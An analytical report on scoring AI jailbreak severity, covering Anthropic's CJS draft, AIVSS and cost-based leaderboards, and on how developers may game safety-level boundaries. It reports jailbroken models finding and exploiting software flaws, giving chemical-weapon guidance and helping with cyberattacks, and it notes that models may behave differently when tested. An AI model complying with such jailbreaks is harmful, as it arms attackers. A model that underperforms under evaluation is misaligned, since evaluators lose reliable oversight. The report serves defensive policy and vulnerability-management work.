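Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 only days after Anthropic launched it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the jailbroken model identified software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

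Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the reported demonstrations. The company called the finding a borderline case involving routine defensive work. According to Resilient Cyber, the government was concerned that anyone who could get offensive cyber abilities out of a leading model would be a national security risk.

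Anthropic judged severity by what the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had, while the government judged it by what the jailbroken model could produce. Because no shared scale specified which measure to use, they could have agreed on everything the model did and still disagreed about severity.

Anthropic's comparison also left room for doubt. Reproducing a demonstration with a weaker model shows that the weaker model can match Fable 5 in that case. But on harder targets, the same jailbreak might let Fable 5 do much more than the weaker model could.

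Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirmed that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The models returned on 1 July, but there was still no agreement on how serious the jailbreak had been.

### How Anthropic's scale works

Days later Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Project Glasswing. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 for informational findings, then CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each "several times more serious than the last". A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

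| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if the attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | 4 if the output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
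| Discoverability | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public or might as well be |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a security expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. Capability gain is also lower when much of the output is wrong. If a jailbroken model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only three are real, an expert still has to find the three.

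If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. Judgement can then raise the level but not lower it. The possible reasons Anthropic gives for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

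*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a basic database attack like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The second example shows why the scale needs the stop at zero. Without it, a public and easy trick could score points on the other axes although it gives attackers nothing new. But the stop also makes the step from 0 to 1 on capability gain far more important than any other. A jailbreak that scores 2 on each of the other three axes is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but has a sum of 7 if the gain is 1. The distinction between no gain and a slight gain matters more when the technique is broader, easier or better known.

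The June dispute was about that step. If weaker public models could do everything the jailbreak made possible, the capability gain was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If Fable 5 was somewhat more reliable or worked on harder targets, all four axes would count. The scale would not have settled the dispute, and it uses Anthropic's comparison rather than the government's. But it would have made clear to both sides that the next experiment was to test the jailbroken Fable 5 and the other models on fresh targets of varying difficulty.

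### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw, made public in December 2021, in a very widely used logging component. Assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw then, the jailbreak would have given attackers a large capability gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives no gain and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the level falls because the baseline for comparison has changed.

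The CVSS base score, by contrast, rates the flaw itself, so a rater would give Log4Shell the same base score in both years.

A moving baseline makes sense for a team deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that only does what a free scanner can do would hardly slow an attacker down. It is less useful for tracking danger over time. A CJS-0 jailbreak adds nothing to what public tools can do, but its output could still harm people running unpatched software. A fall in the average CJS level could mean that safeguards have improved, or only that public tools have become more dangerous.

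The baseline can also become circular. Suppose jailbreaks for three companies' models all let attackers find the same flaws. If raters include the other two jailbroken models in the baseline, each jailbreak has zero gain, although fixing all three would take the ability away from attackers. If raters include only what other models do without a jailbreak, all three might get a high level. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed" resources, which could mean either baseline.

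Developers knew about this difficulty before the Fable 5 dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the "baselining challenge" an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) added that today's advanced cyber capability may become "commonplace defensive practice".

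Discoverability can instead raise the level. A jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows scores 0 on this axis, but it gets the full score the day somebody posts it online. The level could therefore rise in July because of the post and fall in September because another company released a stronger model, without any change to the jailbreak or the jailbroken model. A CJS level needs a date and a description of the baseline so that later readers can interpret it.

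### Adding scores on an exponential scale

Sums of ordinal scores depend on how the levels are numbered, but Anthropic could defend its sum by arguing that each extra point multiplies the danger by a fixed amount, as in logarithmic risk matrices. Multiplication also suits jailbreaks, because the expected harm from one plausibly depends on how many attackers get it, what share of them can use it, how many targets it works on, and how much it helps with each.

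This defence works only if a point is worth about the same multiple on every axis. Consider two jailbreaks.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A gives experts a powerful new ability against one target, and only a trusted reporter knows about it. B gives a little help with several tasks, and ordinary testing would uncover it. Their sums are equal, so they have the same provisional level wherever Anthropic puts the boundaries between levels.

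If each point of capability gain multiplies the danger by ten and each point on any other axis doubles it, A comes to 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 and B to 10 × 2⁴ = 160, so A is 125 times as serious as B. If the multiples are reversed, B is 125 times as serious as A. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but gives no multiple for any axis, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

The two jailbreaks also need different responses. For A, the urgent job may be to warn the maker of the vulnerable software, while for B it is probably to retrain the classifier before more people find the technique. Publishing the four scores with the level, as FIRST requires for CVSS, would preserve this information with little extra work.

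The level numbers are also easy to misread. If "several times" means that each level is four times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 is 64 times as serious as a CJS-1, but readers may assume it is only four times as serious. Labels that showed the true ratios helped people in the British experiments on risk matrices, but Anthropic can't simply add such labels because nobody has measured the ratios between CJS levels.

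Severity levels for individual jailbreaks also can't simply be added up to give a level for the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Because an attacker needs only one, a hundred interchangeable jailbreaks are not a hundred times as dangerous as one, and fixing any one of them achieves almost nothing. A developer could truthfully report fixing 99 severe jailbreaks while the one that remained let attackers do as much as before.

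### Judgement that can only raise the level

The Log4Shell example shows why the scale leaves room for judgement. A technique that finds only one flaw scores 0 for breadth, even if the flaw is in widely used software. Anthropic says that a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in such software could justify a level above the calculated one, even if the technique were narrow or unreliable.

Forbidding reductions makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower level once the sum is known, but the developer can still score the axes low. The survey of CVSS users found that some raters choose a level and then pick the answers that produce it. A rater who thinks CJS-3 is too high can't lower the level afterwards, but can get a lower one by scoring the technique as harder to discover.

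The rule also skews the remaining mistakes toward ratings that are too high. Suppose that among 100 jailbreaks the sum puts ten one level too high and ten one level too low. A perfect reviewer would correct the ten low ratings but have to leave the ten high ones. That is probably the right way to err when missing a dangerous jailbreak does more harm than making an unnecessary fix. But if one company often raises levels and another rarely does, their totals will no longer be comparable. Readers would learn much more from "CJS-3, raised from CJS-2 because no fix is available" than from "CJS-3".

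Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a "solid foundation" but objects that they leave out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic can reply that it can't know how every customer uses its models, which is also why software vendors publish only CVSS base scores. Resilient Cyber expects that, as with CVSS, each organisation will have to adjust the level to its own circumstances and most won't do so.

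### AIVSS and the average that lowers scores

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes more account of what an AI agent can do. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, is developing it for many kinds of AI flaw, including poisoned data and misaligned agents. The project's description, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, describes CVSS as insufficient for AI, partly because crafted inputs can manipulate a model's behaviour.

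Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, applied AIVSS version 0.5 to 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay for things on a user's behalf. They gave each threat a CVSS version 4.0 base score. They then scored ten traits, such as autonomy, tool use, memory and interaction between several agents, as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or fully present (1). The ten scores add up to an agent-risk score from 0 to 10, and the final calculation is

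AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agent-risk score) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation.

The researchers set threat maturity at 0.97, the value for attacks that have working demonstrations but no known use against real systems. They set mitigation at 1, which assumes no protections.

In one threat, an agent reuses a payment mandate, the signed record of what the user has authorised. A single agent reuses it step by step, but several agents can all use it at once. In another, an attacker feeds the agent misleading information before the user signs.

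| Threat | CVSS base score | Agent-risk score | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused mandate, one agent | 8.9 (High) | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) |
| Reused mandate, several agents | 8.9 (High) | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) |
| Misleading information before signing | 8.3 (High) | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) |

Aviv and colleagues call the ten traits "amplification factors", but including them lowered all three scores. The CVSS and agent-risk scores are averaged, so agent risk raises the result only if it exceeds the CVSS score. With the 0.97 multiplier, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 needs an agent-risk score of at least 9.5 to keep that score. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and none of the agent traits would score 4.9, or Medium.

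AIVSS does better at comparing agent threats with each other. Reusing a mandate is more dangerous when several agents can do it at once, and the score rises from 6.3 to 6.7 to reflect this. Aviv and colleagues chose the average because it stays between 0 and 10 and weights both parts equally. The problem comes from applying CVSS's old band boundaries to the new scores. A company that promises to fix everything rated High within a week would have to meet that deadline for the reused mandate under CVSS but not under AIVSS.

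A formula could avoid this by moving the score part of the way from the CVSS result towards 10. With an agent-risk score of 4 out of 10, the reused mandate's score would rise four tenths of the way from 8.9 to 10, to about 9.3. The agent traits would then never lower a flaw's score. The weights would still be arbitrary, and a trait such as memory use would still count as much as an agent's ability to rewrite its own instructions. AIVSS has since reached version 0.8.

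Aviv and colleagues also tested whether other people would reach the same bands. Eight raters from universities and industry each assessed 15 threats by answering 11 CVSS questions and scoring the ten traits. The researchers calculated bands from these answers, and 111 of the 120 matched the original assessment. That is far better than the results in the survey of CVSS version 3.1 users, although that survey deliberately chose troublesome flaws.

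Raters agree partly because the score is insensitive. Changing one trait from absent to fully present moves the score by less than half a point, while the Medium band is three points wide. A threat in the middle of Medium needs about three such changes to become High, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Two raters can therefore differ substantially about how an agent works and still put the threat in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but with only 25 threats its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

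### Scoring the output or the cost of an attack

*JEF Framework Expansion* describes how 0DIN, a company that collects reports of flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The score combines ratings of how much prohibited content a model produces with the jailbreak's "blast radius" and how easily an attacker can point the technique at other subjects. The content ratings run from 0 to 100 and cover subjects that include nerve agents, anthrax and the text of Harry Potter.

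The content ratings measure fidelity rather than capability gain. A model that reproduced a chapter of Harry Potter perfectly would score high on fidelity, but a reader could get the same chapter from a library. Raters can measure fidelity more consistently because they compare the output with a known answer and don't have to decide what other tools can do. But fidelity ratings don't show whether dangerous information is secret or already well known.

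FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards for developers, prefers to measure cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Unlike CJS levels, these dollar figures can be used in arithmetic. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

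Cost partly reflects ease of weaponization and discoverability, which CJS treats separately, but not how much damage the jailbroken model could do. A result of "held" also means only that FAR.AI's attacks failed. Less than a week after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Who decides how severe a jailbreak is

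Gleave has reported many jailbreaks to developers, and he and Barton-Cooper complain that "labs listen, but contest severity". Developers also decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a report. According to the article, developers often grade reports by rubrics that outsiders can't see, and a flaw that one developer rates as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

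Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have a reason to give jailbreaks low severity grades, because companies like to say that their models withstood outside testing. They base this mainly on their own experience. People who find jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a severe finding brings them more credit and sometimes more money. But the developer decides the grade, and confidentiality agreements often prevent the finder from disputing it in public.

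Many jailbreaks never receive a severity level. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. His email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

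Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to produce similar ones for other catastrophic risks. A public rubric would help with the problem they describe, because a researcher could score a finding before submitting it and the developer would have to say which of the four scores it disputed. The two could then settle a disagreement over breadth by trying the technique on more tasks, whereas a researcher can't test a reply like "We don't consider this severe."

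They also want independent experts to hear appeals. If a developer overrode the experts, its leadership would have to sign off, and published statistics would include the override. In the longer term, they would like a clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer. It would be based on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. A single grader would at least make levels comparable across companies. But it would need to be able to test many companies' models, because capability gain depends on what other models can do.

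Resilient Cyber likewise doubts that people will trust a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It still supports a common scale because it expects jailbreaks to persist, citing a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If developers can't eliminate jailbreaks, they need some way to decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's worst case is a separate scale for every company and regulator, and it considers AIVSS the most natural place for a shared one. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the US National Security Agency. Moving the scale to AIVSS would give other groups a say, but the developers would still have one too.

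The industry has so far taken a different approach. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, says it grades capability gains, scope and how easy jailbreaks are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to three of the four CJS axes.

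The Frontier Model Forum is a practical place for a common scale because its members already exchange this kind of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement they signed in March 2025 to share details of vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. With a shared scale, a company that passes on a jailbreak can also indicate how urgently the others should check their own models. But the Forum's members build many of the models the scale will cover, so a researcher who thinks a company has rated a jailbreak too low would still need someone outside the Forum to appeal to.

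## How level boundaries reward gaming

The people who rate a model or a jailbreak often work for the company that bears the cost of a high rating, and most of that cost comes from crossing a single boundary. Suppose a model that scores 50% or more on a test needs safeguards costing $30 million, while a model that scores less needs none. Lowering a score of 51% by two points would save the developer $30 million, but lowering a score of 30% or 80% by the same amount would save nothing. The developer therefore has a strong reason to scrutinise results just above the boundary and little reason to scrutinise any others.

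In this section, gaming means changing the level without changing the danger, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Repeating a test can do this. Suppose the boundary between two levels is 50%, the model's true score is 51%, and results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of three points. A single run comes out below 50% about 37% of the time. If the team repeats the test until a result falls below 50%, up to three runs in all, it ends up below the boundary about 75% of the time. The team conducts each run honestly, and may have a plausible reason for each repeat, such as a software fault.

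The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Economists can measure the effect by looking for bunching, which means unusually many cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee did this for Japanese cars in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan's fuel economy targets fell in steps as cars got heavier, so a car just over a weight boundary had an easier target than one just under it. Ito and Sallee found clusters of models just over the boundaries, and when the government moved the boundaries, the clusters moved too. They estimated that carmakers had added an average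 of 110 kg to about 10% of vehicles in response. The extra weight increases fuel use, which the targets were meant to reduce.

Nobody can run this test on AI safety levels. Ito and Sallee had thousands of cars to compare, while a leading developer releases a handful of models a year and often publishes no exact score for the level. One model just below a threshold does not prove gaming. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define a frontier model. More efficient algorithms explain this pattern better than avoidance does, because many of the models were far below the line, Anthropic disclosed the fact itself, and since June it has asked lawmakers to lower the line to 10²⁵.

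### Where each aggregation rule is weakest

The cheapest way to get a lower level depends on how the rater combines the findings.

| Aggregation rule | Cheapest way to a lower level |
|---|---|
| Highest score | Leave out the test most likely to give a high score |
| Average | Add tests on which the model will score low |
| Sum | Argue down the axis with the weakest evidence |
| Every condition required | Dispute the condition that is easiest to dispute |
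| Committee's judgement | Change the question the committee answers |

Under the highest-score rule, an extra test can raise the level but never lower it, so developers have an incentive to run fewer tests. If the level is based on the average score instead, a developer can lower it by adding irrelevant tests that score low. For example, adding two tests with scores of 1 to a set with scores of 4, 4 and 1 lowers the average from 3 to 2.2.

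When scores are added together, a low score on one axis can offset a high score on another. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease of use and 1 for discoverability, and the High level starts at a total of 8. Taking one point off any axis makes it Medium. The capability score may come from careful experiments, while the discoverability score is a guess about how long a stranger would need to find the technique. A rater who wants a lower level can reduce the discoverability score without disputing the experiments.

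When a level requires several conditions, a developer can avoid it by persuading reviewers that just one is unmet. If there are three conditions and the developer has an independent 20% chance of succeeding on each, its chance of avoiding the level is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The reviewers and the developer may never discuss the conditions that matter most for safety.

A committee can resist all of these moves, since its members can notice a missing or irrelevant test. But whoever writes the committee's question can still influence the level it chooses. If the evidence is inconclusive, members may answer no both when asked whether it shows that a model is over the threshold and when asked whether it rules this out. The first answer leads to the lower level and the second to the higher one. In May 2025, Anthropic used both wordings for the same virology test, one for Opus 4 and the other for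 Sonnet 4.

### Six ways to lower a level

A developer that wants a lower level has at least six ways to try to get one. For most of them, the public record shows that developers had the opportunity, and sometimes that they made a questionable choice, but not that they intended to game the result.

Weak elicitation is the easiest way to game a level boundary, because it only requires doing less work. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise several frameworks from early 2025 for treating measured performance as the limit of what a model can do, when a test gives only a lower bound. Models may also behave differently when tested. There is good evidence that weak elicitation happens. For example, ChatGPT agent's biology scores fell when it stopped doing long research. There is no public evidence that a developer has weakened elicitation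 on purpose, but outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberate failure from an ordinary one.

Developers have openly used their choice of baseline to argue about how severe a finding is. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the Fable 5 jailbreak was a borderline case, it compared the output with what weaker public models could do. That may well have been the right comparison, but Anthropic chose it after seeing the finding and while its products were off the market, so it had an obvious interest in the result.

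The choice of tests is harder to judge, because developers often replace tests for good reasons. For example, OpenAI's replacement for a possibly leaked cyber test supported a higher level for Astra. The closest documented case of one-sided checking is Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, where the company followed up only on the alarming answers. Whatever the motive, this has much the same effect as repeating a test until it gives a low score.

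Test timing matters because a model keeps changing until its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers got from months to days, and that some tests used earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that those versions were practically the same as the final ones. The report is evidence that commercial deadlines shorten testing, which makes low scores more likely. It doesn't show that anyone chose a date to stay below a threshold.

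A developer could split a domain so that its model falls just short of every threshold, though no developer is known to have done so for this reason. For example, it could replace one threshold for biological weapons with four, for designing, obtaining, producing and spreading a pathogen. The British defence ministry has warned about the same trick in accident splitting. Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones, but the two need different kinds of help, and a model that assists with either can still cross a threshold.

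The sixth lever is to rewrite the threshold or the duties attached to it. Developers have done this, and because the changes are dated, outsiders can compare them with what the company knew at the time.

### Rewritten thresholds

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of attacker a developer must be able to stop from stealing a model. The new version no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights or can request additional access. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it met ASL-3. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

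The change itself is defensible. Stopping an engineer who works with the weights every day is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, and a standard that nobody can meet doesn't protect anything. But Anthropic made the change eight days before the standard first applied, which makes it look like a response to the release date. Readers could have treated the same change as a judgment about insiders if it had come a year earlier. The label "ASL-3" did not change.

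When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the tracked domains and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating influence operations. In August 2024, it had rated GPT-4o Medium in persuasion and Low in every other domain. The removal may have an innocent explanation, since a company can reasonably conclude that propaganda calls for rules on use rather than a capability threshold. But removing a domain also removes its risk level, which no test result could do. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law. This suggests that outside rules can restore a domain that a company has removed.

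The same revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A model could then keep the same level but face weaker requirements. Announcing any adjustment is a real protection, but the clause still makes one company's safeguards depend partly on its least careful capable rival. If several companies adopted it, a single careless release could loosen the rules for all of them.

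In February 2026, Anthropic made the biggest rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, which ended the automatic commitment to pause. Its main reason was that the world might be less safe if it stopped while others continued. Collman and colleagues note that the original 2023 policy also promised to manage Anthropic's finances so that it could afford a pause, and that the March 2025 version had dropped this promise. They found no such promise in any other company's framework. A pause is more expensive for a company that hasn't planned for one, so dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to drop the commitment later.

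Anthropic also raised its threshold for automated research. In early February 2026 it was asking whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and called the answer a gray zone. By July its policy used a far higher threshold: replacing all of its research scientists and engineers, or doubling the pace of progress. The change came just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached the old threshold.

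In November Anthropic announced that it had met the new threshold, based on a forecast, before its current models had shown as much. That counts against the cynical reading, since a company that had moved the threshold only to stay under it would have waited. However, meeting the threshold no longer forces a company without a clear lead to stop, so Anthropic had less to lose from the announcement than it would have under the first version. The trade-off is that harsher consequences give developers more reason to avoid a level, while milder ones may lead to more honest labels.

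### Perplexity as a common yardstick

One answer to vague thresholds is to use a number that is hard to dispute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of writing and code.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of

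−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of ½ would score 0.69. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70.

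OpenAI is close to that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that the company's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model from November scored 0.732. At the recent rate, the score would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

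On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, as OpenAI's own models illustrate. The index in the table is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

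| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four models. A safety limit depends on the most a model can do, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

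Kaplan's second objection is based on Goodhart's law. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, training partly for a different objective, or letting the test and training data differ in format. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. They would also cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't buy a model for its low loss. But to look worse on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and an auditor could catch the lie.

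The third objection is that a limit would lead companies to use smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning, a combination Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's evidence for this is thin. In four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest to 2.67 in the largest, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary.

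There are also simpler ways to distort the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot this at once, but subtler versions exist, and it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could also change their perplexity.

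A developer's choice of how to split text into tokens also affects its score. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem.

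A cap on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as frontier capability, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a cap, with companies putting all their effort into the later stages of training.

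The critics disagree with each other less than it seems. Pachocki listed among his own caveats that perplexity does not reflect later training, and he never proposed using perplexity alone. Larsen and colleagues call perplexity gameable, but less so than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they would support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforced it. So perplexity is easier to game than a broad capability index but harder to game than a committee's written judgement, which most safety frameworks now rely on.

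Kaplan's point about cost also applies to tests Anthropic and OpenAI already use. No ordinary customer wants a model that is good at making biological weapons, so a low score on such a test costs a developer nothing and may save it a great deal. By Kaplan's reasoning, tests of dangerous abilities are about as open to gaming as perplexity. His remedy also works less well for models a company keeps to itself, because no customer can check whether the published score is too low. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access like their own staff's, and for unreleased models that access would matter more than the choice of index.

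### Reasons to revise, and reasons to rate high

Developers can fairly reply that thresholds have to change. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for setting them before development to avoid ad hoc decisions, but also expects developers to refine them as AI advances. Limits on computing power show why. The Forum warned in February 2025 that better algorithms might let small models become dangerous, and Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ operations have since confirmed this. Keeping the old limit would now leave capable models uncovered.

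Critics accept some revisions too. Collman and colleagues regret the lost plan for a pause, but they approve of Anthropic's decision to redefine its safety levels as sets of safeguards instead of descriptions of models. The useful distinction is whether a company makes a change before or after it knows which models the change will affect. A developer that has to make a late change could publish the level its current models would have had under the old wording. Readers could then see whether the revision had altered any level, which they need to know to judge the motive.

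Companies can have reasons to want high levels as well as low ones. Collman and colleagues think developers are under intense pressure to understate risk, since an honest total might frighten investors and lawmakers. But a high level can be good publicity. When Altman told the public that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity, he was also telling them that it was very good at cybersecurity. A company that already has expensive safeguards may also gain if high levels become normal, because smaller rivals would have to buy the same protections.

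Rating a model too high also does harm, which gives developers an honest reason to resist high ratings. Safeguards block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and if every new model is rated High, the label no longer helps anyone decide which models to examine first. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

These pressures don't cancel out. Publicity gives a developer reason to report a high level mainly when the product can stay on sale, as GPT-5.3-Codex did at High. When crossing a boundary would delay a release or stop research, the company loses far more than it gains in prestige. Levels just below such a boundary therefore deserve the most distrust, especially if the developer set the boundary, ran the tests and wrote the question.

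## Alternatives to a single level

Developers have reason to game a boundary when the consequences depend entirely on which side of it a result falls. The alternatives in the table are to replace the level, publish more of the evidence beside it, or have someone other than the developer assign it.

| Alternative | What it keeps | What it costs | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision table | The combination of answers behind each action | Experts must agree on every row in advance | Fewer urgent repairs; no results on attacks yet |
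| Probability estimate | How much likelier one harm is than another | Data on outcomes, or many experts' time | Good for software flaws, unchecked for AI catastrophes |
| Published profile | Each finding, its uncertainty and any dissent | Readers' time and some confidentiality | Weak |
| Shared tiers | Comparability between companies | Years of work on tests, and a body with legal powers | Long use for nuclear and biological hazards, not for AI |

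### Decision tables

In 2019 Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and other critics of CVSS at Carnegie Mellon published an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw and looks up the combination of answers in a table, which gives an action instead of a score. A company that writes software and a hospital that runs it can use different tables, because they have different decisions to make. Nobody adds or averages the answers, so the steps between them don't need to be equal.

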